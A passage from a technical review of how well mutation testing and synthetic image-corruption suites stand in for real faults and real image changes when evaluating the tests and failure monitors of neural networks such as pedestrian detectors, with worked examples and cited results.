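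This is evidence against the narrowest form of the competent programmer hypothesis, in which "close to correct" means one token away. It is much weaker evidence against coupling, which concerns which tests detect a fault, not what the fault looks like in the code. For example, a programmer might forget to check whether a value exists before using it. A mutant that keeps the check but makes it always succeed has different code but behaves the same way.

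Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, measured how closely the code of each mutant matched the code of the real fault and, separately, how much the tests that failed on each overlapped. For 417 of 592 real faults, at least one mutant failed exactly the same tests as the fault.

A mutant's resemblance to a real fault is weak evidence that it will behave like one in a test. Ojdanic and colleagues divided the mutants into quarters by how similar their code was to the real fault's. The most similar quarter included a mutant that behaved exactly like the real fault for 58% of the faults, compared with 55% for the least similar quarter. They also tested DeepMutation, a tool trained to write faults from about 787,000 bug fixes. Its mutants matched the behaviour of fewer than 10% of the faults, compared with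 65% for PiTest, although DeepMutation also made far fewer mutants.

### Mutation scores and the size of the test suite

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault. The correlation was usually moderate or strong. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, suspected that suite size explained much of this correlation. A larger suite kills more mutants and detects more faults, even if killing mutants has nothing to do with detecting faults.

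They sampled 10,000 test suites of varying sizes for each of 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection ranged from 0.35 to 0.75, in line with the earlier result. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations fell to about 0.05 to 0.20.

Even so, Papadakis and colleagues found that the top-scoring tenth of suites were significantly more likely than random suites of the same size to detect 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

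These findings are compatible because few mutants are related to any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues found that about 1% of mutants behaved even moderately like the real fault, although most faults had at least one mutant that behaved much like them. Just and colleagues found that when the test that revealed a fault ran no new lines of code, it killed only two additional mutants on average.

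Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants and two of them are coupled to a certain fault. Adding the test that detects the fault raises the mutation score by 0.2 percentage points. Two suites of equal size can easily differ by several points for unrelated reasons, so the score is a poor guide to which suite contains that test. But a developer who keeps writing tests until almost no mutants survive will probably have to kill those two as well. Most real faults can therefore have a coupled mutant even though the score only weakly predicts whether a suite will detect them.

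### Applying the argument to a neural network

Using mutants to evaluate the tests of a neural network means borrowing an argument that relies on four premises:

1. A competent programmer wrote the program, so each real fault is a small departure from correct code.
2. The program gives the same result every time, so one run is enough to tell a mutant from the original.
3. A wrong result shows that the program contains a fault.
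4. Tests that kill the mutants also detect more complex real faults.

Panichella and Liem presented a critical reflection, *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues cite it to support their view that the classical hypotheses do not carry over directly to machine learning and need careful reconsideration. The hypotheses fail to different degrees.

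A training algorithm sets a network's weights, often millions of them, and there is no correct set that a competent person was aiming for and narrowly missed. The original network is not a correct reference either, because a mutant may differ from it by detecting a pedestrian that the original misses.

The competent programmer hypothesis makes more sense for the training program and the data, because people write the program and prepare the data. An engineer can choose an unsuitable learning rate or mislabel some images, and a mutation operator can imitate either mistake. But Ahmed and colleagues note that real faults in deep learning often combine several problems in the data, the network's design and the training settings, while the usual mutants contain one change each. A small change in the training program can also alter every weight in the network, so a small fault in the code can have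 large effects.

Training is also random because the starting weights and the order of the examples usually vary from run to run. The same program and data can therefore produce networks that disagree about individual images. Suppose developers train a pedestrian detector ten times and two of the resulting networks miss a certain cyclist. If one network trained with a planted fault also misses the cyclist, the developers cannot tell whether the fault was responsible. They would have to train the faulty version repeatedly too and compare how often each version misses the cyclist. Ahmed and colleagues do this, so they treat whether a mutant is killed as a matter of probability.

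Developers can avoid the randomness of training by altering the weights of a trained network, so that the mutant differs from the original only in the alteration. But the result applies only to that network, not to retrained versions of it.

A single wrong answer is also weaker evidence of a development mistake in a network than in a program. If a program that should return the smaller of 1 and 2 returns 2, somebody has made a mistake that a programmer can find and correct. But even a soundly trained network makes errors, and these need not come from a mistake that a mutant could imitate. To show that a mutant is worse than the original, developers therefore have to test both on many images and find a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, whereas a monitor has to react to one image at a time.

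The coupling premise could still be true of networks, but the software results are weak evidence for it, so it has to be measured on networks directly. In a program, a test kills a mutant only if it runs the altered line, produces a different value there and carries the difference through to the output. A test often has to meet similar conditions to detect a more complex fault on the same line, which plausibly explains why coupling is common. In a typical image network, almost any image passes through most of the weights, so almost any image meets the first condition. An image that reveals a change to one weight may still fail to reveal a gap in the training data.

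Using mutants to evaluate a monitor also assumes that a monitor which detects artificial failures will detect natural ones. A software test has a chosen input and an expected result, and it kills a mutant when the mutant's output differs from that result. A monitor in a car has to recognise a failure from signs such as an unusual image or unusual activity inside the network, because it has neither the correct answer nor an undamaged copy of the network for comparison. An altered weight might cause very unusual activity, which the monitor would detect, while a pedestrian missed on a clear day might leave the activity looking normal. The monitor could therefore catch the altered weight and miss the natural failure, even if every test image that exposed the altered weight also exposed the natural failure.

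### Why coupling does not give a detection rate

Coupling supports the claim that a test suite that kills the mutants is a good one. But estimating coverage requires matching detection rates on synthetic and natural failures, and these rates can differ widely even when coupling holds perfectly.

Suppose a program has 100 mutants and ten real faults. Ninety of the mutants are so crude that any test kills them. Each of the other ten is coupled to a different real fault, and exactly the same tests detect both.

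| Suite | Mutants killed | Mutation score | Real faults detected | Share of real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 95 | 95% | 5 | 50% |
| C | 100 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

The mutation score ranks the suites correctly, and a developer who improves a suite until its score reaches 100% will have found every real fault. But the score is off by 90 percentage points for suite A and 45 for suite B as an estimate of the share of real faults detected. The same would be true of three monitors with these results.

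Ojdanic, Khanfir and colleagues warn that redundant mutants, which die whenever certain others do, distort the score. If we remove them in this example by counting the ninety crude mutants as one, the scores become 9%, 55% and 100%, which are much closer to the true shares. But this works only because each remaining mutant corresponds to exactly one real fault. If the program also had five faults like those for which Just and colleagues found no coupled mutant, suite C could still score 100% while detecting only ten of the fifteen faults.

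The 73% that Just and colleagues measured is the share of faults with at least one coupled mutant. It can't serve as an estimate of coverage either, because it doesn't measure the share of failures that anything detected, and it counts each fault once, no matter how often that fault caused a failure.

The experiment on Space found nearly equal average detection rates for mutants and real faults, which is the kind of result a coverage estimate needs. Andrews and colleagues could establish this only because they had 38 real faults for the comparison.

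## Mutated neural networks compared with real training faults

The evidence for coupling in ordinary software has little bearing on neural networks, so researchers have had to compare mutated networks with networks that contain real mistakes. They make the mutants either by changing the data or the training program and then training a new network, or by training a network normally and damaging it afterwards. A fault planted before training affects learning as a real mistake would, so it should be the better imitation, but it takes much more computation to produce.

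### Planting faults before training

DeepCrime is a tool that plants faults before training. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived its mutation operators from three studies of real faults collected from Stack Overflow, GitHub and interviews with developers. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test reveals those. They defined 35 operators and implemented 24.

One DeepCrime operator gives random wrong labels to a chosen share of the training images in one class, such as pictures of the digit 7. Others delete part of the data, add noise to it, lower the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or replace the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). DeepCrime then trains the network from scratch.

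Most operators have an adjustable setting, such as the percentage of data to delete. DeepCrime looks for the weakest setting at which the training data still kill the mutant. It tries the most aggressive setting first and then repeatedly halves the range, moving to weaker settings as long as the data kill the mutant.

DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two groups' accuracies on a set of images. The images kill the mutant if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and is at least half a standard deviation. This difference can be very small. If a digit classifier's accuracy varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, an average drop of about 0.07 points is enough, or seven extra errors in 10,000 images.

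The mutation score measures how sensitive the test images are to mutations compared with the training images. For example, the training images might kill every mutant that lost more than 5% of its training data, and the test images only those that lost more than 25%. The operator can remove up to 99% of the data, so the test images' score for it is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79.

All this training takes a lot of computing time. Humbatova and colleagues trained models 13,400 times to try 670 settings on five systems. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites an experiment in which generating and analysing DeepCrime's mutants took more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier.

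### Damaging a trained network

DeepMutation++ alters neural networks after training. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists eight of its operators. Two change weights by multiplying them by random noise or shuffling them. Three change neurons by blocking a neuron's output, reversing its sign or swapping two neurons in the same layer. The other three remove, add or duplicate a whole layer.

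None of these changes requires retraining, so the tool can make many mutants quickly. But it selects what to damage at random, and the results vary widely. When Kim and colleagues applied the sign-reversing operator twice to the same digit classifier, the accuracies of the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points. The layer-removing operator didn't change this network's predictions because it could only remove dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and have no effect afterwards.

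Kim and colleagues built a tool called MuFF to make such mutants more controllable. Its operators shrink selected weights:

$$w' = w\,(1-\lambda)$$

With λ = 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.35. The weight never changes sign, so the damage grows gradually with λ, and MuFF can search for the smallest λ at which the training data still kill the mutant. MuFF also makes more copies of a mutant until its estimated average accuracy is stable. It generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

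Both groups of researchers judge mutants by sensitivity, which is how far the mutation score falls when they remove the difficult inputs from the test set. On the digit classifier, DeepCrime's score fell by 88% and DeepMutation++'s by 14%. Kim and colleagues report that MuFF's sensitivity is on average 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime's.

High sensitivity helps show whether a test set is good enough, but it doesn't measure how closely a mutant resembles a real fault. It could also bias a test of a monitor. The easier test set for the digit classifier contained only the 4,813 images, out of 10,000, that the original network classified with full confidence, so a highly sensitive mutant fails mainly on images the original was less sure about. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence would plausibly catch these failures more often than natural failures in which the network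 is confident and wrong.

### What the filters remove

DeepCrime can exclude trivial mutants and mutants that the training data cannot kill. It counts a mutant as trivial if, on average, the original model gets at least 90% of the training inputs right where the mutant gets them wrong. DeepMutation++ discards mutants whose accuracy falls below a threshold. Kim and colleagues warn that this threshold is hard to set, because a poor choice can leave no mutants or only ones that behave just like the original.

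These filters make sense for improving a test set, since developers learn nothing from a mutant that every image kills or that no image can kill. Estimating coverage instead requires faults that escape the developers' tests, as in Natella's work on ordinary software. Discarding badly degraded mutants makes the sample more realistic, because a badly degraded network is unlikely to end up in a car. But the filters also discard mutants that no test can tell from the original, and real faults of this kind are the most likely to be released, so the sample becomes less realistic.

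Humbatova and colleagues' experiments removed far more mutants for being unkillable than for being trivial. Of the 670 mutants, only 280 were killable, and 13 were trivial. For a network that steers a simulated car, 8 of the 15 applicable operators never produced a killable mutant.

A killable fault can still end up in a vehicle on the road, because developers with a faulty network usually have no fault-free version to compare it with. They may not notice that mislabelled images have reduced a detector's accuracy from 98% to 97%. But the filters still distort the mix of faults. If a monitor is worse at catching failures caused by slight faults than those caused by moderate ones, a test without slight faults will overstate the monitor's coverage.

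### Comparing a mutant with a real fault

Ahmed and colleagues compare mutants with real faults one test input at a time. They train several networks with a faulty training program, several with its corrected version, and several with each mutant of the corrected version. They then pair every faulty or mutated network with an original, meaning a network from the corrected version. An input kills a mutated network if the paired original classifies the input correctly and the mutated network does not. The killing probability (KP) is the share of pairs in which this happens. They calculate KP for the real fault in the same way.

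Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's killing probability that the fault matches:

$$CS = \frac{\sum_t \min\bigl(KP_M(t),\,KP_F(t)\bigr)}{\sum_t KP_M(t)}$$

Here t runs over the test inputs, M is the mutant and F the fault. Behavioural similarity has the same numerator but divides by the larger of the two probabilities for each input:

$$BS = \frac{\sum_t \min\bigl(KP_M(t),\,KP_F(t)\bigr)}{\sum_t \max\bigl(KP_M(t),\,KP_F(t)\bigr)}$$

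Suppose there are four test inputs and five trainings, so that a probability of 0.6 means three pairs out of five.

| Input | Mutant | Fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Coupling strength is 1.0/2.0, or 0.50, and behavioural similarity is 1.0/2.6, or 0.38.

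Input 3, on which only the real fault causes failures, has no effect on coupling strength. Adding a hundred more inputs like it would leave coupling strength at 0.50 but reduce similarity to below 0.02. A severe fault therefore makes high coupling easy to achieve. For example, if the real fault has a killing probability of 0.9 on every input and the mutant has 0.1, coupling strength is at its maximum of 1, while similarity is 0.11.

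### Results for 86 real faults

Ahmed and colleagues applied these measures to 86 faults from four public collections. Sixty-seven were in training programs, often an unsuitable activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) or a badly chosen training setting. The other 19 were in the training data, such as missing values, duplicates and wrong labels. The researchers trained every version five times.

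DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault. Ahmed and colleagues ran DeepMutation++ once with its default settings and once with a range of strengths, altering from 1% to 100% of the weights or neurons. These runs produced medians of 30 and 16 mutants per fault. For each real fault, they found which approach had the highest median score.

| Faults on which the approach scored highest | Before training | After training, default settings | After training, range of strengths |
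|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling strength | 56 | 9 | 21 |
| Behavioural similarity | 64 | 1 | 21 |

Results also varied by operator. Most operators applied before training had a median coupling strength above 0.50, and the best were near 0.60. The best operator applied after training, which blocks neurons, reached about 0.50. Median similarity was about 0.15 to 0.25 for operators applied before training and below 0.20 for those applied after it. The best operator applied after training therefore did about as well as the weakest applied before it. Operators that remove, add or duplicate layers did worst.

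Ahmed and colleagues resolved ties in favour of mutation before training because that approach more often produced exceptionally realistic mutants. But it also produced at least five times as many mutants, which gave it more chances to produce one. For at least four of the 86 faults, the typical mutant scored zero under every approach, because the test data were so easy that the mutants got almost nothing wrong. The rule counts these ties as wins for mutation before training, but it doesn't affect the statistical tests, which compare the medians directly and show a clear advantage for mutation before training on both measures.

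Mutants represented data faults less well than program faults. Coupling was lower, and similarity stayed below 0.4, whereas a few mutants matched program faults almost perfectly. DeepCrime can delete data or change labels, but this only partly imitates a data set with duplicates, missing values and inconsistent entries. This is a serious gap for a pedestrian detector, because failing to label people and leaving out types of scene are among the most likely mistakes in developing one.

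### How much of the score is due to chance

A coupling strength of 0.60 is hard to interpret because a network with no planted fault can also score well. Suppose soundly trained networks get a difficult image wrong in one training run out of five. If we pair an original with a soundly retrained copy, the original will be right and the copy wrong in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of pairs, so the copy's killing probability is 16%. If a real fault makes the network miss this image half the time, the fault's killing probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The smaller of the two is the copy's full 16%, so the copy counts as perfectly coupled to the real fault on this image, even though it doesn't have that fault.

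The ranking of the operators suggests that this could matter. The operator with the highest median coupling strength removes the validation set, the held-out data developers use to monitor training. The one with the highest similarity changes the dropout rate. These are the only two operators that were applicable in Humbatova and colleagues' experiments but never produced a killable mutant. They may do more damage in other networks, but their top rankings are surprising. Scoring correctly retrained copies against the same 86 faults would show how much of the 0.60 comes from ordinary variation between training runs.

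Using only five trainings, by contrast, lowers both scores. Suppose a mutant and a real fault each give the network a 50% chance of failing on each input, and the original is always right. Their behaviour is identical, so both scores should be 1. But with five trainings each, the measured probabilities will differ by chance from input to input. Over many inputs, coupling strength would be about 0.75 and similarity about 0.61. The low similarities therefore exaggerate the difference between mutants and real faults, though probably not by enough to explain values around 0.2.

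### What the scores imply for coverage

The experiment didn't include a monitor, so neither score is a detection rate. The scores also do little to limit what a monitor's detection rate could be. For example, suppose a mutant causes failures on 100 images and a real fault causes failures on 260, with 60 images in common. Coupling strength is 60/100, or 0.60, and similarity is 60/300, or 0.20. Both would be good results for a mutant in this study.

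Suppose a monitor detects 90 of the mutant's 100 failures. At least 50 of these must be among the 60 shared images. Nobody has tested the monitor on the fault's other 200 failures, and it might detect none or all of them, so its detection rate on the real fault could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

Even this range depends on the monitor reacting to a shared image the same way in both networks, which a monitor that checks internal activity may not do.

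The results support the weaker conclusion that developers looking for test images that expose training mistakes should prefer mutants made before training. Ahmed and colleagues recommend adding some made after training when the budget is limited.

### Selecting mutants to reduce the cost

Ahmed and Makedonski tried to reduce the computation needed for mutation before training by leaving out its least useful settings. They scored each mutant for realism, using behavioural similarity, and for resistance, which is high when few inputs kill the mutant and those inputs kill few other mutants. They grouped the settings into 123 families, such as deleting between 5% and 15% of the data, and kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants scored above the median on both measures.

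They made this selection on three of the four fault collections and checked it on the remaining one, defect4ML. The number of mutants there fell from 4,939 to 2,194, a 55.6% reduction, while median realism and resistance hardly changed. The share of mutants above both medians rose from 22.1% to 26.6%. It would be 25% if realism and resistance were unrelated. The selection therefore saves more than half the work on faults it wasn't tuned to, but doesn't make the typical mutant more realistic.

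The preference for resistant mutants also has a drawback when testing a monitor. The selection removed every setting of two operators, one that changes the number of passes through the training data and one that disables training in batches. Both were among the best for behavioural similarity in the earlier study, so they were presumably removed because inputs kill their mutants too easily. If real faults cause conspicuous failures, a test of a monitor should include some, or it will understate the monitor's coverage.

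### Doubts about the real faults

All these scores depend on the collected faults being real. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked five collections, including three that Ahmed and colleagues used. They required the faulty code, the fix and the training data to match the original report, and the data to be realistic. Only 58 of the 314 faults they examined (18.5%) met all four conditions.

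Nearly half of the 314 faults came from a collection of array-dimension errors. These usually crash the program, so realistic training data hardly matter for them. In the three collections that Ahmed and colleagues used, 37 of 149 faults (about 25%) met the conditions. The collections contributed 5, 5 and 27 of these, so at most 34 of Ahmed and colleagues' 67 program faults can be among the 37.

Jahangirova and colleagues also tried to reproduce 165 faults, waiving the conditions on training data for the array errors. They reproduced 86 (52%), including 67 array errors and 19 of the 42 other faults. Ahmed and colleagues also had 86 faults, but this is a coincidence.

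Some of the mismatches could make DeepCrime look better than it is. The people who prepared the DeepLocalize collection had reduced the number of passes through the training data in seven faults. Those who prepared DeepFD had removed a fifth of the training data in 11 faults and put it back in the corrected versions. DeepCrime has an operator for each of these changes. If Ahmed and colleagues' sample includes such faults, they were partly comparing DeepCrime's mutants with mutants that other people had made. Jahangirova and colleagues say that making faults this way is not very different from manual mutation testing.

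The collections also have little in common with a released pedestrian detector. About 84% of the faults come from Stack Overflow, where people ask for help because they have already noticed a problem. GitHub has few faults from the middle of development, since programmers tend to upload a network once it works well. Of the 90 faults with realistic training data, 48 involved MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Such differences can greatly change a tool's score. Jahangirova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which automatic repair tools did better on real faults than on mutants, because the mutants were made from more complex networks with larger data sets.

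The corrected versions are uncertain too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, searched for alternative corrections that worked at least as well as the recorded one. When they also counted these as correct, the recall of the best existing diagnostic tool (the share of a program's faults that it identified) rose from 0.31 to 0.61. Killing probabilities depend on which correction serves as the original, so a different choice could change both coupling strength and similarity. The data faults had no official correction, so Ahmed and colleagues tried several cleaning methods and used the one that gave the best accuracy.

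The advantage of mutation before training probably survives these doubts. In defect4ML, both versions of the code matched the original report for 49 of 70 faults, compared with 10 of 39 in DeepLocalize. Mutation before training had the highest median coupling strength for 18 of the 24 faults from defect4ML, but for only 8 of the 18 from DeepLocalize. If altered faults had created the advantage, we would expect it to be larger in DeepLocalize. The exact values, such as 0.60 or 0.25, are less reliable.

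### Random and human labelling mistakes

Wrong labels allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can collect real mistakes and create artificial ones at the same rate. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image, and a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time.

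Wei and colleagues then made synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes as the workers' labels. If workers had called a quarter of the trucks cars, for example, the synthetic version would relabel a random quarter of the trucks as cars. This imitates the workers' mistakes more closely than DeepCrime's operator does, because that operator also picks the wrong class at random. A network trained in the standard way on correct labels reached 92.9% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy when trained on wrong labels instead.

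| Labels used for training | Share wrong | Accuracy with human mistakes | Accuracy with synthetic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker | about 18% | 85.0% to 86.5% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With one worker's labels, human mistakes reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Synthetic mistakes, matched to the human ones in number and in which classes were confused, reduced it by only about 2 points.

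Human labelling errors differ from random ones mainly in which images get the wrong label. People tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, such as a truck that looks like a car. When Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images, the human error rates varied between groups far more than chance would explain. A network can learn to classify trucks of a certain shape as cars if most of them are labelled that way. Random errors have less influence because they are scattered among correctly labelled trucks of the same shape.

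The difference is sometimes smaller. On CIFAR-100, 40% of the workers' labels were wrong, but standard training did only 1.2 points better with synthetic mistakes than with human ones. Some of the labels counted as wrong were arguably correct, such as "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish. ELR, a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with human mistakes than with synthetic ones. Whether synthetic mistakes understate the harm of human ones therefore depends on the images and the training method.

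Wei and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark by Jiang and colleagues (2020), which inserted human-verified wrong labels into two image collections at controlled levels of up to 80%. This lets researchers vary the amount of realistic noise, but Wei and colleagues caution that inserting labels this way may disturb the natural pattern of mistakes.

These experiments measured accuracy and did not test monitors. But Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised human mistakes more easily than synthetic ones. They counted a training image as memorised when the network gave its label a probability above 95%. If the same happens with new images, human mistakes will cause more failures in which the network is confident. A monitor that looks for low confidence would then do better on mutants with random labels than on the real fault.

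### Errors without a development fault

DeepCrime, DeepMutation++ and MuFF all imitate development mistakes, but a network can also fail when nobody has made one. Ahmed and colleagues' measures exclude such failures by definition, because an input can kill a mutant only if the original network classifies it correctly. For example, Humbatova and colleagues' unmutated digit classifier was 99.03% accurate, so it misclassified about 97 of its 10,000 test images. These natural failures add nothing to any mutant's coupling strength or similarity.

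When developers have trained a pedestrian detector well, none of the pedestrians it misses are missed because of a development mistake. Mutants therefore wouldn't test the monitor on these failures, even if they perfectly matched every possible development mistake.

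## Image corruption suites compared with real image changes

A corruption suite changes the images but not the network, so it can make even a soundly trained network fail. It is also easy to build, because the test images already have labels and a blurred picture of a truck is still a picture of a truck. But a digitally blurred picture differs from a photograph taken out of focus, and researchers disagree about how well results on one apply to the other.

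### How a suite is built and scored

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption suite. It applies 15 distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images, producing 75 altered versions of every image. The distortions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). To add fog, a program lays a random cloud pattern, different for each image, over the finished picture.

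Some distortions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For distortion c, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where E<sub>s,c</sub> is the share of images that the network gets wrong at strength s. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 distortions.

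Suppose a suite contained only fog and brightness, and a baseline network and a new one had these error rates, in percent:

| Network and distortion | Undistorted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fog | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New, fog | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 245 |
| Baseline, brightness | 40 | 42 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 250 |
| New, brightness | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 125 |

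The new network's corruption error is 245/350, or 70%, for fog and 125/250, or 50%, for brightness, so its mCE is 60%. The mCE measures errors relative to the baseline's, so it is not a failure rate. The new network gets 37% of the distorted images wrong.

A network can also get a lower mCE because it is more accurate on undistorted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's undistorted error before dividing. For fog, this gives (245 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 97%. Fog raises the new network's error by an average of 29 percentage points and the baseline's by 30, so the new network does better in fog almost entirely because its error is lower even without fog.

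Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undistorted images, but its mean corruption error (mCE), which is also measured relative to AlexNet, was 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any change in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

### Choices that determine the result

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over distortions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world, but their score weights all 15 distortions equally. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that nobody can be certain of the real frequencies, so Hendrycks and Dietterich had little alternative.

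Equal numbers of images produce unequal numbers of failures. In the example, fog causes 245 of every 370 failures, or 66%, and the strongest fog alone causes 20%. If a developer pools these failures to test a monitor, the mix of failure classes will depend largely on the chosen thickness of the fog.

Developers can use real photographs to decide how strong to make artificial corruptions. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) presents a suite of 23 distortions for networks that count people in crowds. It keeps the contrast and colour saturation of its artificial rain, and the brightness and saturation of its snow, within the ranges found in photographs of real weather. This prevents unrealistically heavy rain, but it doesn't show that a network makes the same mistakes in artificial rain as in real rain.

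Hasan and Peng also caution that different distortions at the same level aren't equally difficult. In their tests, blurring the distant part of the scene raised counting errors by 99% on average and cast shadows raised them by 12%, but different strengths could have changed the order. Seven of their distortions remove or hide people, so they corrected the head counts to match. Otherwise a network that correctly counted the people still visible would have been marked wrong.

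Stronger distortion doesn't always make the task harder. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, added rain to a driving video and ran DROID-SLAM on it, which estimates a camera's path from its images. The system's position error fell from 111.9 metres in the lightest rain to 87.9 metres in the heaviest.

The choice of distortion matters even within a single category such as blur. Suites usually imitate poor focus by spreading each point of light into a disk. Real lenses produce other shapes, which vary with colour. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) compared these lens blurs with disk blurs matched on measures of image quality, and found that many networks performed differently on the two. A monitor's detection rate on disk blur may therefore be a poor estimate of its rate on lens blur.

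ImageNet-C also applies its distortions one at a time, apart from light JPEG compression on every image. A photograph taken at dusk can be dark, noisy, blurred by a long exposure and marred by headlight glare all at once. A network may classify images correctly under each of these changes alone but fail when they occur together.

### Whether scores carry over to natural images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluates 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The paper calls a distribution shift natural if nobody has modified the images. Its main example is ImageNetV2, which other researchers made by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but all the standard classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2.

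A classifier's accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2. To find out whether a training method adds anything beyond this, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\bigr)$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is classifier f's accuracy on the original test set, acc<sub>2</sub> is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β gives the shifted accuracy that standard classifiers with the same acc<sub>1</sub> typically reach. If classifiers that score 80% on the original set usually score 70% on the shifted set, one that scores 80% on the original set and 73% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 3 points.

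Among classifiers with special training, effective robustness to image distortions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explained about 6% of the variation. Some distortions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 better than others, but training on them did not make classifiers substantially more robust to natural shifts.

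The results were better for ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Classifiers trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images in varied ways, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Training on synthetic distortions can evidently help with some natural shifts.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, suspected that the choice of distortions was part of the problem. For 40 candidate distortions, they measured how far training a network on one made it robust to another. They then grouped distortions with similar patterns of shared robustness into six categories, including blurs, colour changes and lighting changes. Finally, they randomly generated thousands of suites and compared how much accuracy 21 networks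 lost on each suite with how much they lost on five natural collections.

Suites that covered more categories were better predictors. Suites of six distortions had an average correlation of 0.668 when they drew three from each of two categories, and 0.716 when they drew one from each of six. Suites with three distortions from every category averaged 0.748. Suites were also better predictors when they represented the categories evenly. When Laugros and colleagues took suites with two distortions per category and swapped some so that a few categories dominated, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

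These rules are useful for designing a suite, but the gains are modest, since ImageNet-C already reached 0.702. ImageNet-C also predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the balanced suites did, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examines semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a network labels every pixel as road, person, car and so on. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary weather. The researchers applied the ImageNet-C distortions to Cityscapes images at the middle strength and compared the networks' scores on them with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

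| Synthetic distortion | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night are a good reason to keep collecting images of real adverse conditions, although they conclude from the average that researchers no longer need to. Oddly, artificial frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

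Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study lists 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) trained on Cityscapes. With 26 independent networks, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly −0.04 to 0.65 for fog, 0.40 to 0.85 for frost and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many of the networks are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Snow seems to be a better proxy than fog, but frost's advantage over fog is doubtful.

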